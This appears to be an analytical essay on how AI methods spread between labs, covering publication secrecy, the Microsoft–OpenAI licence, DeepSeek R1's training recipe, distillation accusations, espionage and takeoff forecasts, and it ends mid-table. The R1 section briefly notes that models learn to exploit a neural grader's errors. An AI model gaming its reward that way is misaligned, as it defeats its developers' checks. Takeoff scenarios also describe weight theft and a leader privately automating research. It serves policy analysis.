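The companies that now sell access to their models and withhold their methods used to publish those methods. In June 2017, eight Google researchers published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, the design that most leading models now use. Most earlier language models processed a sentence one word at a time. A transformer calculates how much each word matters to every other and processes all the words together, which lets developers split the work across many chips and train much larger models. The paper gave the equations, layer sizes and training settings, and its best translation model took three and a half days to train on eight chips, so other labs could easily check the result.

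OpenAI released its first GPT model, a transformer trained to predict text, a year later. It published its methods too, and in 2020 it disclosed that GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and listed the sources of its training text, so Google could learn from OpenAI as well. But OpenAI was the first to turn the technology into a hugely popular product, ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. Three months later, Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, told his staff that OpenAI had kept up by reading Google's papers, according to the Washington Post's *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up* (2023).

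Google lost much of its lead by publishing the transformer. How much publication affected the speed of frontier progress depends on how soon someone else would have found the design. Academics in Montreal had published its central technique, attention, in 2014, so another lab might have developed it within a few years.

### Why companies gave their methods away

Google had published valuable methods before. In 2004, Dean and his colleague Sanjay Ghemawat described how the company split very large calculations across thousands of unreliable machines, which any rival search company would have wanted to know.

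Companies published partly to recruit researchers. Many AI researchers came from universities, where careers depend on publications. Dean's department, which he ran much like a university, produced nearly 500 papers between 2019 and early 2023. DeepMind, a London lab that Google bought in 2014, started from the premise that its staff would only do research and wouldn't have to make money, according to Sifted. Its papers also brought it prestige. In 2022, DeepMind produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers.

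For Google, the extra profit from keeping know-how exclusive (von Hippel's Δ*R*) also looked close to zero, as it had for the Cornish mine owners, who didn't sell engines. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* reported that Google's parent company took in nearly $283 billion in 2022, mostly from search advertising, and that executives worried public demonstrations of AI might damage that business.

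ChatGPT changed estimates of how much language models were worth commercially. By 2023, OpenAI was on course to earn more than $1 billion a year from them, and people had begun asking chatbots questions they would once have typed into Google.

### Papers wait for products

In February 2023, Dean told Google's researchers that they could publish their work only after the company had used it in products. OpenAI released GPT-4 the following month, with a technical report that gave test results and described safety work at length. The report left out the model's size and architecture, the hardware and computing power used to train it, the training method and the make-up of the data. OpenAI cited the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models.

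Google merged its two main AI groups into Google DeepMind in 2023, and the combined group later tightened its publication rules further. The Financial Times reported in April 2025, citing seven current and former researchers, that authors often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), a summary of the report, also describes a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now," one researcher told the newspaper. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research.

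A six-month embargo holds rivals back only modestly at the present pace of research. If algorithms double in efficiency every year, a leader's algorithms would be about 1.4 times as efficient as those of a rival that learned everything from the leader's papers. If automation made research ten times faster, six months would cover five doublings, and the leader's algorithms would be 32 times as efficient. DeepMind's embargo would then withhold far more progress, even if its length stayed the same.

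The stricter rules did not keep Google in the lead. By August 2026 it had lost ground to OpenAI and Anthropic and had missed three release dates for its Gemini 3.5 Pro model, according to Fortune (2026). Engineers blamed the delays on too little attention to AI coding. Google might have done even worse if it had kept publishing freely.

The rules may also have led some researchers to leave DeepMind. In the second quarter of 2023, it hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 it hired only about two. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports these figures from the company Zeki Data, whose researchers think the publication rules made DeepMind less appealing. However, current and former staff also mentioned low morale, large cash offers and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before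 they went public.

Freedom to publish no longer seems to have been decisive for these people. Over the preceding year, 25% of those leaving DeepMind joined Anthropic and 14% joined OpenAI, although both are secretive too. A lab that restricts publication while its competitors stay open should find it harder to recruit. But once all the leading labs restrict it, researchers who want to work at the frontier have nowhere more open to go, so attracting them, the main reason for publishing, becomes a much weaker reason.

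Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the transformer paper and later helped lead Google's Gemini project, joined OpenAI in June 2026. Dean left Google two months later to start a company with Ghemawat. An embargo on papers does nothing to stop knowledge from spreading through hiring, and may cause more of it to spread if it makes researchers more willing to leave.

### Competition or safety?

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how many of 100 items they disclosed about their main models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. This overstates the change, because 55 of the items were new and some of the others were stricter than before. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 and withheld it in 2025.

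In 2020, developers of notable models released their training code about as often as they withheld it. By 2025, they withheld it for 80 of 95 models and made it open source for four, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

The table shows the share of items that each of six companies disclosed in the 2025 index. For the models that Wan and colleagues assessed, the first three companies sold access and the last three released the weights.

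| Topic | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | DeepSeek | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources of training data | 8% | 25% | 33% | 33% | 17% | 17% |
| Training compute | 0% | 0% | 11% | 22% | 44% | 11% |
| Basic facts about the model | 0% | 25% | 0% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Risks | 60% | 60% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Safeguards | 80% | 80% | 40% | 0% | 20% | 0% |

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed far more about risks and safeguards than about how they built their models. OpenAI's two stated reasons, safety and competition, would both lead to this pattern. A company worried about dangerous AI would publish safety findings and withhold training methods, as Bostrom recommended, and one worried about competitors might do the same because risk tests do little to help a rival build a better model.

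The timing of Google's restrictions suggests a commercial motive. A dangerous method doesn't become safe once Google has added it to a product or six months have passed, but by then Google has had its commercial head start. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, DeepMind also held back research that showed its own models performing poorly and research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Publishing the research on OpenAI's models could have made AI safer.

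OpenAI had a more serious safety argument. Its co-founder Ilya Sutskever told The Verge in March 2023 that the company had been wrong to share its research so openly. Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* recounted his view that AI would become so powerful that giving it away would make no sense. A company that believed this might reasonably stop publishing before its models became dangerous. But Sutskever said in the interview that competition was still a more important reason than safety for withholding research, though he expected this to change.

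Neither reason explains the secrecy about data well. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba disclosed most of the basic facts about their models but little about where their training data came from. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage disclosure. Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion.

Competition explains most of what companies withheld up to 2025, and legal risk explains much of the rest. Concern about safety is easier to see in what OpenAI and Anthropic chose to disclose, because they revealed much more about risks than Google, which faced the same competition.

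A developer's motive for keeping a method secret affects whom it might share it with later. A developer concerned about safety could still give the method to a rival it considers careful, but one protecting a commercial advantage has most reason to hide it from its closest rivals, who could make the best use of it.

### Companies that kept releasing their models

Meta was the main American exception for several years, releasing the weights of its Llama models. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained why in a 2024 open letter. Meta didn't make its money by selling access to models, so it lost little by giving them away. Zuckerberg also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's technology, and expected outside developers to improve Llama and make it cheaper to run.

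A company with these motives may stop sharing when its business changes. In July 2025, as Meta was spending heavily on a new laboratory to build superintelligence, Zuckerberg wrote that, for safety reasons, the company would have to be careful about what it released. Of the six companies in all three editions of the index, Meta had the highest transparency score in 2023 and the lowest in 2025.

By then the most prominent open-weight developers were Chinese. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so a popular free model can bring it customers who need servers to run the model. DeepSeek had less to sell, but it published the training method for its R1 reasoning model in January 2025. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, argued in a 2024 interview that secrecy gives only a temporary advantage when a technology is changing fast. He thought a company's lasting advantage was its staff. Publishing helped to attract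 them, he said, and Google had once published for much the same reason.

A developer that is behind also has no lead to lose by releasing its model, and it can win users from companies that charge more. Chinese developers have another reason to release their models, since foreign customers who wouldn't send their data to China can run an open-weight model on their own computers.

These developers were still releasing weights in 2026. OpenRouter is a service that passes customers' requests to many models. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) found that eight of the ten most-used models there in August 2026 had open weights, and that Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. OpenRouter handles only part of the market, and its customers can switch models easily, which probably favours cheap ones.

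Open weights give rivals less help than the early papers did. Mozilla looked at 16 notable open releases and found that none came with full information about the training data, so a rival still has to work out much of the training recipe. If a Chinese developer took the lead, it would have more to lose by releasing its weights, and might follow OpenAI and Google in keeping them secret.

### The Microsoft–OpenAI licence

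Open-weight developers give their technology to everyone, whereas OpenAI licensed its technology to one company, Microsoft, a partner that later became a competitor. Microsoft first invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, became its exclusive cloud provider and sold its models to businesses.

Under the original licence, Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's new technology once OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The two companies changed these terms in October 2025 and again in April 2026.

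| | Original terms | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models and products | Exclusive licence until AGI | Licence through 2032, even after AGI | Licence through 2032, no longer exclusive |
| Research methods | Licence until AGI | Licence until 2030 or AGI, whichever came first | OpenAI stops sharing most frontier research |
| Who decides when OpenAI has reached AGI | OpenAI's board | OpenAI, if an independent panel agrees | No longer affects the licence |
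| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Share of revenue | Share of revenue until AGI | Share of revenue through 2030, up to a cap |

Microsoft receives far more of OpenAI's technology than an ordinary customer does. Under the October 2025 terms, it had rights to the models' weights and architecture, and to the code for running and adapting them. It had access for a shorter time to the confidential methods OpenAI used to develop its models, which the agreement classed separately as research. The agreement excluded OpenAI's consumer hardware. Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI by itself, but with limits on computing power if it used OpenAI's technology to do so.

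The April 2026 revision of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft let OpenAI sell through other cloud companies. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI 20% of what it earned from OpenAI's models, while OpenAI continued to pay Microsoft 20% of its own revenue. "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty," a person familiar with Microsoft's position said in The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026). OpenAI said it was winding down the transfer of frontier research to Microsoft, except for what Microsoft needed to sell products.

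Microsoft and OpenAI were becoming more direct competitors at the time. By June 2026 Microsoft was building its own frontier models (Sweezy 2026, *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*). It still relied heavily on OpenAI, and an analysis of its filings suggested that around 70% of its AI revenue depended on the company (Corden 2026, *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*). OpenAI kept selling its competitor access to its models but stopped teaching it how to build them, as the search-engine model would predict.

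Microsoft is also a major shareholder in OpenAI, with a stake of about 27% in October 2025, so it benefits when OpenAI does well. Hanson had wanted rivals to own shares in each other, but OpenAI has no similar stake in Microsoft that would reward it for sharing a discovery.

The original AGI clause would have ended the trade at about the time takeoff began, when access would have mattered most. Without it, Microsoft can keep using OpenAI's products during a takeoff, at least until 2032, but will learn much less about how to make their successors. It also might not get OpenAI's best system, because the October 2025 agreement classed models built only for internal use as research. If that definition still applies, OpenAI could build an automated AI researcher and use it to improve its own models without giving Microsoft access.

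## 2024 to 2026: how long a method stays with one developer

Secrecy delays rivals only if they can't get the same methods another way. The best-documented case is the reasoning model, a language model that learns to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI showed the first one, o1, on 12 September 2024 and kept its training method secret. A little over four months later, on 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well as o1 on competition mathematics, and published its weights and a training recipe.

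### What o1's announcement gave away

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the AIME, a difficult American mathematics exam, with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for OpenAI's previous model. The company credited large-scale reinforcement learning and said o1 kept improving with more training and more time to think about each question. It did not describe the learning algorithm or the rewards. It also hid o1's raw reasoning from users, partly for competitive advantage, so rivals could not train models on it.

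Outsiders could still work out a good deal about how o1 worked. Before its release, a lab might have expected a reasoning model to need a separate search program, like those in chess computers, to explore many lines of thought and drop the bad ones. *o1 a technical primer* concluded that o1 had no such program and had learned through reinforcement learning to search within the text it wrote. This was the simplest design, so a rival could try it first.

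Just knowing that an approach works can make it worth trying. Suppose an experiment costs $20 million and would be worth $100 million if it succeeded. A lab that gives it a 10% chance expects to get back only $10 million and should spend the money elsewhere. If a competitor's success raises the estimate to 60%, the expected return is $60 million and the lab should go ahead.

The research group Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners ran soon after the first one did. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months of its release, using limited public information. Several labs likewise produced reasoning models within months of o1.

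The four months between o1 and R1 don't include the time before OpenAI announced o1. News reports described an OpenAI reasoning project called Q* in November 2023, ten months before o1 appeared. Counting from then, OpenAI was ahead of R1 for at least 14 months. A developer may therefore protect a method for longer by delaying the product than by releasing it and keeping the method secret.

### What DeepSeek published

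*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) described two models. The first, R1-Zero, started from DeepSeek's existing language model, V3, and learned to reason by trial and error, without human examples of reasoning.

For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. A simple program then checked them, for instance by comparing a final number with the known solution or by running the model's code on test cases. Correct answers earned a reward, as did answers that set out the reasoning in the required format. Training then made the better answers in each group more likely and the worse ones less likely. The size of each adjustment depended on

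*A* = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation,

where *r* is the answer's reward.

If four of the 16 answers are right, and right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is right, it gets +3.87, so the model learns most from rare successes on hard questions. An older standard method needed a second neural network, usually about as large as the model, to estimate how well an answer was going. Comparing answers within a group made that network unnecessary.

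R1-Zero trained for 10,400 rounds of 32 questions each, answering every question about 16 times, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek first trained V3 on a few thousand readable examples and then applied reinforcement learning. It then trained the model on selected good answers and applied reinforcement learning again, this time also rewarding helpfulness and safety. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME.

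The paper, which DeepSeek later expanded, also explains that DeepSeek avoided using neural networks to grade reasoning because a model learns to exploit the grader's errors during long training. Other labs that read this could skip an expensive failure, which is the kind of saving Arrow had in mind when he argued that researchers need to know one another's results.

It is hard to tell how much DeepSeek relied on OpenAI's work. DeepSeek had published the group-comparison algorithm in February 2024, seven months before o1, so the two companies' work already overlapped. But Guo and colleagues acknowledged that the web pages used to train V3 included many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3 may have learned from them indirectly, though they said DeepSeek had not added such answers on purpose. After R1's release, OpenAI said it was reviewing evidence that DeepSeek might have improperly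 distilled its models.

By publishing its method, DeepSeek also helped its richer competitors. Epoch AI points out that rich labs copy poorer ones too, especially when the poorer ones release their models.

Even with a complete recipe, a rival needs perhaps three months for a new training run, during which the leader keeps working. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers, still use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, which suggests that they can't simply copy finished methods. If automation speeds up the search for new methods more than it shortens training runs, a follower will fall further behind during each training run than it does now.

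### Hiring

Many of the leading American labs are in California, where most contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor have been void since 1872. The state's courts also refuse to block a move just because the new job would inevitably draw on the old employer's secrets. A researcher can therefore leave one lab and start at another almost immediately.

Business Insider reported in April 2025 that DeepMind barred some of its British staff from working for competitors for up to a year. British courts enforce such restrictions when they are reasonable. If rivals reproduce a new method in about four months, much of what a researcher knows will no longer be exclusive after a year away.

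California employers can still sue over trade secrets, but the law protects specific confidential information, not an employee's general skill. In 2017 the driverless-car company Waymo sued Uber, alleging that an engineer had downloaded about 14,000 files before leaving. Uber settled the next year for shares worth about $245 million. Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer in August 2025 and sued OpenAI a month later, alleging theft of its secrets. Such cases are easier to bring when somebody has copied files, because a researcher who only remembers that an approach failed leaves no download record.

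Hiring probably does more to keep the leading companies close to one another than to help those further behind, because richer labs can outbid the others for staff. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Some researchers still move from richer labs to poorer ones, such as from OpenAI to the French company Mistral AI.

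How much a new employee brings depends on how much insiders know that outsiders don't. One AI safety researcher guessed that access to a single company's private information would be about as useful as seeing all public information and industry rumours 2.5 months early. AI company staff the researcher asked gave a similar answer on average. This informal estimate was about usefulness for making AI safe, and the researcher thought secret algorithms were the least important part of the private information. A competitor looking for algorithms might value it differently. The researcher also expected insiders' advantage to grow during a takeoff, because the leading company might delay its releases and rumours might stop circulating.

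### What distillation can transfer

DeepSeek openly distilled R1, using its answers to train several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The table shows their scores on the AIME and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Parameters in use at a time | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
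| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The largest Qwen model kept most of R1's ability, although R1 has 671 billion parameters, only some of which it uses for each word. Smaller models kept less.

Distillation also takes relatively little text. About 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) are enough to distil R1, and Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude models. Even the larger figure is less than 1% of the 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek used for V3's initial training.

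Epoch AI guesses from patchy evidence that distillation can cut the computing power needed for a broadly capable model several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Distilled models tend to be worse at recalling facts, and they may do better on well-known tests than in general use. Their developers still need to do their own reinforcement learning to get good reasoning across many kinds of task. A leading developer can also keep its strongest model to itself so that rivals can't distill it.

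Distillation therefore helps followers catch up much more than it helps them overtake, so on its own it doesn't advance the frontier. It could even slow progress there by reducing what leaders earn from their research. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, made a similar complaint about open-weight models in July 2026, calling the Chinese model Kimi K3 a force for slowing AI down.

### The accusations of 2026

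In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Earlier that month, OpenAI had told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek and other Chinese companies were distilling its models. DeepSeek had not commented publicly on OpenAI's claims when Liu reported them in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (2026). In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of a still larger campaign. Alibaba had not responded to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when the paper published Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026).

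The sharpest dispute was over Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, said the US government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build K3. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* also described a screenshot in which K3 called itself Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, found that K3 did so in a significant share of its answers.

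Moonshot denied that K3 was a distilled copy. Li (2026), in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*, reports that Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's business with corporate customers, credited the company's own design work. Moonshot said that changes to the model's structure had made it about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as its predecessor. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes researchers who pointed to a lack of evidence for the American claims of IP theft.

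China's Ministry of Commerce also rejected the accusation and argued that distillation is common in both countries (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, translated by the research centre CSET). After several US agencies issued a joint advisory in September, the ministry called the allegations groundless and threatened countermeasures (Chen and Li 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). OpenAI then made its own accusation against Moonshot, as Ruberry (2026) reported on 30 September in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

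The fact that a model calls itself Claude is weak evidence of deliberate copying. V3's training data contained answers from OpenAI's models that people had posted online, and K3 could have picked up Claude's answers the same way. Records of who used Claude, and for what, would be stronger evidence. The two sides' explanations are compatible, since Moonshot could have made a 2.5-fold improvement by itself and still saved computing power through distillation. Ball criticized K3 but accepted that distillation alone couldn't explain its performance.

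### Espionage

Spies and thieves, such as the convicted former Google engineer, can obtain information that a model's answers don't reveal, including code, training settings and the model's weights.

Historians disagree about how much time espionage saved even in the best-studied case, the Soviet atomic bomb. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* recounts that Soviet spies passed on about 10,000 pages from the American bomb project. Two spies independently supplied the design for a plutonium bomb, and the Soviet Union tested a copy in August 1949. The historian David Holloway estimated that it could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying. Another historian, Michael Gordin, questioned whether the Soviet Union saved any time, because its scientists checked the stolen information so laboriously. He did think they gained a good deal of certainty. Holloway's estimate seems more plausible,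 since checking a design is usually easier than inventing one.

An AI lab could check a stolen method by trying it on a small model first, which would be much easier than checking a bomb design was for Soviet scientists. The core of R1's method would fit on a page, but a researcher's judgement about which experiments are worth running is harder to convey in a document. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that stolen ideas will matter less if AI advances mainly through greater computing power.

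Stealing a method also helps a rival less when the rival could soon reproduce it anyway. Stealing o1's method on the day it was announced might have saved a company like DeepSeek about four months, while stealing it in November 2023 could have saved more than a year.

### How far behind are the followers?

Epoch AI measures the gap between the best open-weight models and the best models of any kind using an index that combines many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which no model was clearly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. For example, Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026 and scored 151.6 on the index. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November 2025, but the margin of error on both scores is several points.

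This rule favors open-weight models, because it counts one as having caught up unless the older model is better by a statistically significant margin. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to score higher, the lag rose to six months.

An independent analysis compared open-weight and closed models on 17 tests, using about 110 cases in which an open-weight model matched a closed model's earlier score. It found a much larger gap between them on private tests, whose questions developers can't easily train on, than on public ones.

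| Measurement | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3) |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| Nine public tests, 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Eight private tests, 2026 | 8 to 10 months |

The rise in Epoch AI's estimates doesn't show that followers are falling further behind, because the two estimates use different averaging methods and the newer one lies well within the older one's margin of error. The lag also varies widely around these averages. Epoch AI found that Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 briefly matched the best closed model in 2024, whereas it had taken about 14 months for an open-weight model from DeepSeek to catch up with GPT-4.

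The independent analysis did find that the gap has widened since R1's release, on both public and private tests. The difference between the two sets of results suggests that open-weight developers tune their models to public tests more than closed developers do, so the private figures are probably closer to the truth. The private figures may still be somewhat too high, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions private, and faulty hosting can lower a model's scores. The analysis also relied on an AI model to judge which cases to include, although the analysts overruled some of its judgements.

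Companies that keep their methods secret are much closer to one another. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 157 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156. These differences are too small to be sure which model was best, so secrecy had not given any of the three companies a clear lead among released models. This could be because they hire one another's staff, make the same discoveries, or each have enough computing power to make up for the methods they lack.

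These figures cover only released models. If the leader is using a much better model internally, its true lead is longer than any of these estimates.

### Separating methods from computing power

A lag in performance doesn't reveal how much of a leader's advantage comes from its methods. Mertens and colleagues tried to separate methods from computing power with a regression, a statistical technique that estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others fixed. Their equation was

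ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(*C*) + period effect + developer effect + remainder,

where *y* is a model's score on a broad knowledge test, after a correction for guessing, and *C* is the computing power used to train it. The left side stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where gains in the raw score become small. With everything else equal, ten times the computing power would take a model from 50% to about 69%.

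Mertens and colleagues calculated their 7.5-fold gain from shared progress using a period effect of 0.69 for models from July 2024 to March 2025, relative to models from before October 2023. Dividing 0.69 by 0.79 gives 0.88, and 10 to the power of 0.88 is about 7.5. The same conversion, applied to developer effects, gives Microsoft about 60 times the computing efficiency of small developers and DeepSeek 2.3 times.

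The score rose from 30% for Meta's Llama 2, the best model of the first period, to 85% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best of the last. That is a rise of 2.5 on the stretched scale.

| Source of the gain | Contribution |
|---|---|
| More computing power | +2.9 |
| Progress shared by all developers | +0.7 |
| Developer's own advantage | +0.3 |
| Features of the particular model | −1.3 |

The contributions add up to slightly more than 2.5 because of rounding. GPT-4.5 was inefficient for an OpenAI model, but so much computing power went into it that this hardly mattered.

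The regression estimates OpenAI's efficiency at about ten times that of a small developer, but the margin of error is so wide that OpenAI could have no advantage at all. The same is true of Anthropic. The 60-fold figure for Microsoft is more precise, but Microsoft trained mostly small models. Developer effects also include any benefit from distillation, or training on another model's answers, so a company that used it could appear to have superior secret methods. Even within companies, efficiency differed 41-fold between models near the top and bottom of the range.

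Almost all the shared progress appeared before mid-2024, and the regression shows none between the second period and the third. Methods may have stopped spreading, or progress may have moved to reasoning models, which Mertens and colleagues left out because they had no data on the computing power such models use while reasoning. The study therefore can't show how much o1's method was worth or how quickly its value spread. It also relied on outside estimates of the computing power behind many large closed models, though the main pattern held without them.

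The published figures can still give a rough idea of how far a follower's methods lag. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of the computing power that went into o1, although its figure for o1 is speculative. If the frontier advances 11-fold a year from all sources combined, a four-month lag is a 2.2-fold gap. A follower that is four months behind with a tenth of the leader's computing power must therefore be getting about 4.5 times as much as the leader from each unit of it. If distillation accounts for a threefold saving, the follower's own methods are about 1.5 times as efficient as the leader's.

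With a nine-month lag, as on the private tests, the gap is 6-fold. The follower then needs to get only 1.7 times as much from each unit, and allowing for the same saving from distillation, its methods are a little over half as efficient as the leader's. Whether the followers are ahead or behind in methods therefore depends on which tests measure the lag more accurately.

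## 2023 to 2026: what takeoff forecasts assume about diffusion

Anyone who forecasts takeoff has to decide how much of one developer's progress reaches the others. The measured lags of four to ten months don't show how much does, because a follower can stay four months behind either by copying or by doing its own research. Forecasters have mostly chosen an answer by judgement or left the question out, and their answers range from perfect sharing to almost none.

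### One research effort for the whole world

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, which measured takeoff as the time from 20% to 100% automation, treated AI research as a single worldwide effort. In its model, research spending improves AI software, and the largest training run uses the improved version. No company withholds anything from another, so the model can forecast how fast the frontier moves but not how far one company pulls ahead.

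If companies keep all their methods secret, a model like this overstates progress at the frontier. In the earlier example of three labs with half their progress in common, pooling gives two doublings of efficiency a year and secrecy gives one. A forecaster who wrongly assumed pooling would expect a takeoff of ten doublings to last five years, when it would last ten. The error would be smaller if the forecaster estimated the rate of progress from years when labs were already secretive, because the data would then reflect the slowdown from secrecy. That was hardly possible in 2023, when most of the available data came from years of open publication.

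*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals start three to nine months behind. OpenBrain keeps its best models for its own research, and China's leading project stays close partly by stealing the weights of one of them. If the theft had failed, the Chinese project would probably have been further behind when OpenBrain had to decide whether to slow down, and pausing would have been less risky for OpenBrain.

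The organisation's later AI Futures Model follows a single leading project. According to *Agreements Have a Clock*, its published forecasts for the time from automated coding to AI that dominates top experts have medians of 9 to 18 months and 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years.

A forecast that models only one project can overestimate the leader's speed if the leader currently gets some of its progress from other labs. Suppose a quarter of its progress comes from outside, and automation makes its own research ten times faster. If outside ideas keep arriving at the old rate, the leader's total progress is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 = 7.75 times as fast as before, instead of ten times. Work forecast to take 12 months would take about 15.5. The forecast would still hold if the other labs sped up by the same factor and kept sharing.

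AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* assumes that Chinese developers depend on American ones. It argues that slowing American companies would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. If Chinese developers made most of their progress through their own research, an American slowdown would slow them much less, and the United States could lose its lead.

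### Equal methods and unequal budgets

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) also assumes that progress reaches everyone, but applies the assumption to developers with different budgets. A frontier developer spends more on training every year, while a smaller one spends a constant amount. Both benefit equally from better algorithms and cheaper hardware.

If both start with computing power *C*, their effective computing power after *t* years is

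frontier developer: *C* × (spending growth × algorithmic gain × hardware gain)^*t*

smaller developer: *C* × (algorithmic gain × hardware gain)^*t*.

*From AGI to ASI* gives yearly growth factors of 2.5 for spending, 3 for algorithms and 1.5 for hardware. At these rates, the frontier developer's effective computing power grows about 11-fold a year and the smaller developer's 4.5-fold, so the ratio between them grows 2.5-fold every year without limit.

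Whether this growing ratio matters depends on what people want from AI. A test score can't exceed 100%, so both developers eventually approach it. A cheap smartphone can beat the world chess champion, so someone who only wants to beat humans gains nothing from a stronger program. But the length of the tasks a model can complete has no obvious maximum, so the frontier developer keeps pulling ahead on that measure. Fogelson and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, two developers' scores on a measure without a maximum converge only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power. This is extremely slow, because squaring the computing power adds only a fixed amount to the double logarithm.

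Both kinds of measure matter during takeoff. A follower can automate its research once its models are good enough, even if the leader's are better. But Fogelson and colleagues note that in a winner-takes-all race, the developer with the most computing power might keep winning by a tiny margin even after test scores have converged.

The table shows what happens if the smaller developer no longer gets the algorithmic gains.

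| Developer | Gain per year | Years to a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Growing budget | 11-fold | 2.9 |
| Fixed budget, shared algorithms | 4.5-fold | 4.6 |
| Fixed budget, hardware gains only | 1.5-fold | 17 |

Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that equal access to progress is a simplification, but argue that smaller developers would still catch up in the long run on measures with a maximum, as long as some algorithmic progress still reached them. If none did, the smaller developer in the table would be 14 years late instead of less than two, and a takeoff could easily finish in that time.

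### Whether one country could outgrow the world

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) begins by assuming that countries neither trade nor learn from one another. In its scenario, AI has automated both mental and physical work, so a country can use its output to build more AI workers, which produce more output. Larger economies then grow faster than smaller ones.

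Forethought illustrates this with an equation in which an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. For example, if country A starts with an output of 2 and a growth rate of 10% a year, country B, with an output of 1, starts with a growth rate of 5%.

| Year | Output of A | Output of B | A's output relative to B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 times |
| 5 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 times |
| 8 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 times |
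| 9 | 20 | 1.82 | 11 times |

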